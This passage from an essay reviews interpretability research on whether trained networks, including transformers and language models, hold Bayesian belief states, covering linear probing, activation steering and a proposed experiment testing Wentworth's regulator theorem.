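Mutual information has the same weakness as reading the table's wires, since a complete log of the past would score as high as a belief. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found an example when they compared recurrent networks with ideal Bayesian agents. In some tasks, they could map the hidden states of *untrained* networks onto the Bayesian agent's states about as accurately as those of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network sends almost every history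 to a different state, and so memorises its inputs without having learned anything.

Most of the later evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits symbols. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs together form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's 64 final activations to the correct belief reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs,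 the regression's predictions collapsed to a point.

But in Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that represented only its next prediction would give the same result. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the match with beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

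Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the result to six ready-made language models not trained on such processes. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 hidden Markov models and decoded the belief late in the sequence, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Shuffled and random beliefs gave scores near zero. In a harder control, each symbol in the sequence depended on at most the one before it, yet the belief that the full process would imply was still surprisingly easy to decode in three of the four families of processes. Decoding usually worked better on the true sequences, by roughly as much as the theory predicted, so only part of the high R² reflects belief.

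The models' behaviour alone would not have revealed this. The study's main model typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of a transformer trained on poker games, argues that linear regression should find beliefs because predictions are linear in beliefs. The probability of the next observation is indeed a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, but it doesn't follow that beliefs are linear in a network's activations. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly but has no linear representation of the beliefs. It differs from their trained network much as the table differs from the register.

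A network can also arrive at a belief without updating it step by step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer combine information from all earlier symbols at once. On Mess3, attention added up a separate correction for each symbol, calculated as if the others had not occurred. In the two-alarm example, this method would start at 0.5 and add 0.3 for each alarm that rings, because one ringing alarm alone implies a probability of 0.8. If both ring, the sum is 1.1, which is too large to be a probability. A later stage of the trained transformers turned such sums into something close to the exact posterior.

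### Discarding what the task doesn't need

Wentworth's theorem on stored beliefs shows that an optimal regulator with the smallest possible memory merges observations that give the same posterior and discards information that affects no decision. To test whether trained networks discard such information, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the relevant ones rose, and both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. The irrelevant information was not completely discarded, and with four irrelevant variables in the maze task, the network still carried more bits about them than about the maze.

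Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter test. Their networks learned ten prediction tasks, such as predicting tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and four tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. An ideal Bayesian agent needs to track only a few numbers in these tasks, such as the counts of heads and tails for the coin. The researchers trained one map from the network's states to the ideal agent's and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether a translated state still produced the right output.

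The networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents, and their states translated well into the ideal agents' states. Translation in the other direction sometimes gave the wrong output. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the network may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although both sequences have the same numbers of heads and tails. They note that nothing in the training rewarded the network for merging these states.

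*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on more tasks. In one, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the treasure's door gives 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1, but it sometimes mishears. Some networks learned from reward alone. In others, the memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learned to choose actions. Both kinds came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the networks that learned to predict had states much closer to the ideal beliefs.

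Both designs passed their memory through an equally narrow layer, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. Removing a penalty that kept the predictive network's memory simple made the match worse on most tasks. The better match also helped when the researchers made listening more reliable than in training (80% accurate instead of 70%). The predictive agents lost about 16 on average, and the others about 26.

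These results fit the theorem's conditions fairly well. A network with one task and no pressure on its memory can be nearly optimal without holding a belief in the theorem's sense. Learning to predict works like adding tasks, because any difference between two posteriors that changes the probability of a later observation then affects the score. The penalty on memory partly replaces Wentworth's assumption that memory is minimal.

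### Changing the belief

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformer used the belief they had decoded. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They shifted its activations along the directions the regression had identified, as if to replace one belief with another, and checked whether its predictions changed to match. The predictions hardly changed when they used the regression that decoded beliefs best.

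The explanation is statistical. If one rotates the activations into uncorrelated components, the regression gives each component the weight

w = c/(v + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the belief, v is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0. A component that barely varies can then receive an enormous weight, even if the rest of the network doesn't respond to it. In the Mess3 network, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 92% of the squared weight.

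| Method of finding the direction | Error in decoding the belief | Error in predictions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for directions that change the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

With a suitable penalty, the regression was about forty times less accurate at decoding beliefs but changed the predictions about as well as the direct search did. So the network uses a representation of its beliefs, and the most accurate decoder had identified the wrong directions. Emneby and colleagues found a similar pattern for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, although even the best directions there only halved the error.

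Balcells and colleagues also intervened on their language models. They fitted a map from beliefs to activations, which avoids the problem of tiny variances, and used it to insert a different belief at the last ten positions of a sequence. In the later layers, this changed the models' predictions to match the inserted belief, often with about the usual accuracy, while inserting a random belief did not. However, a belief includes a prediction of the next symbol, and that prediction alone could have caused the change. It is still unresolved whether the rest of the inserted belief affects later predictions.

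None of these transformers' outputs affect the process they predict, so the transformers have no outcome to regulate. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, come closer to regulation by training transformers on records of two simulated agents that respond to each other, though the transformers still don't affect the agents. The transformer represented its beliefs about each agent in separate sets of directions (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions roughly 98% of the way to their new correct values, though some other processes were harder to steer this way.

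Transformers also differ from Wentworth's regulator in that they can look back at the whole sequence, so his theorem doesn't imply that they must store a belief. Shai and colleagues cite an older result that an optimal recurrent predictor must keep everything about the past that helps to predict the future, but concede that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.

The evidence from agents that act is more limited. Mikulik and colleagues translated ideal states into their networks, in effect writing beliefs into an agent's memory, and observed what it did. Kuo and colleagues did the same, and their predictive networks earned nearly the same reward with the translated states as with the originals. But in both studies the inserted belief was the correct one for what the agent had just seen. The studies therefore tested whether a belief is enough to produce the agent's behaviour,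 but not whether a false belief would lead it to the corresponding wrong action.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. They could decode with 100% accuracy on held-out states whether the model had the key and whether the door was open, before it began its written reasoning. Its actions often did not match its apparent beliefs. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Editing its activations gave only limited control over its next action, but replacing its written reasoning with text from another decision readily changed the action.

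Okcu and colleagues measured the mismatch as the value the model lost by not taking the best action given its decoded belief. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. These figures depend on values inferred from the model's choices, and the inferred values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from poor estimates of those values. The model could also see the whole grid, so the experiment provides little evidence about beliefs under real uncertainty.

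An agent may also store a plan instead of a belief, as Wentworth's theorem allows. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a box-pushing agent whose memory contains a plan that one can decode square by square. Adding the agent's own representation of "never" at chosen squares made it plan a different route.

### A direct test of the theorem on stored beliefs

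An experimenter could train a network under the conditions of Wentworth's theorem. None of the experiments above combined limited memory, tasks that arrive late, and a change to what the agent has stored.

The machine with two alarms needs only a third, which is 16 times as likely to ring if the machine is faulty as if it is sound, and 16 times as likely to stay silent if it is sound. The eight combinations of alarms then give only five posteriors: 0.004, 0.06, 0.5, 0.94 and 0.996. The posterior is 0.5 when the third alarm rings alone and also when only the other two ring, so a network can't find the posterior by counting alarms alone.

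A recurrent network would receive the alarms at night and, once they were no longer available, the costs of a needless stop and a missed fault in the morning. During training, the experimenter would penalise the entropy of the network's memory, but lightly enough that good decisions still took priority. Some networks would be given only ordinary jobs, and others jobs with thresholds between every pair of neighbouring posteriors. If training brought the networks close to the theorem's conditions, the memory should settle on two values in the first group and five in the second. Eight values in both groups would show that the theorem is a poor guide to what training produces, although no experimental result could refute the theorem itself, because it is mathematical.

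The experimenter could then swap memories between nights. Two kinds of night have a posterior of 0.5, and swapping their memories should never change an action. Replacing a memory from a night with a posterior of 0.5 with one from a night with a posterior of 0.94 should change the action only for jobs whose threshold lies between those values, such as rush jobs.

Testing a network on tasks with unfamiliar costs would help show whether it stores a probability or a list of plans, although a network with a list might also perform adequately by reusing the plan for the most similar familiar task.
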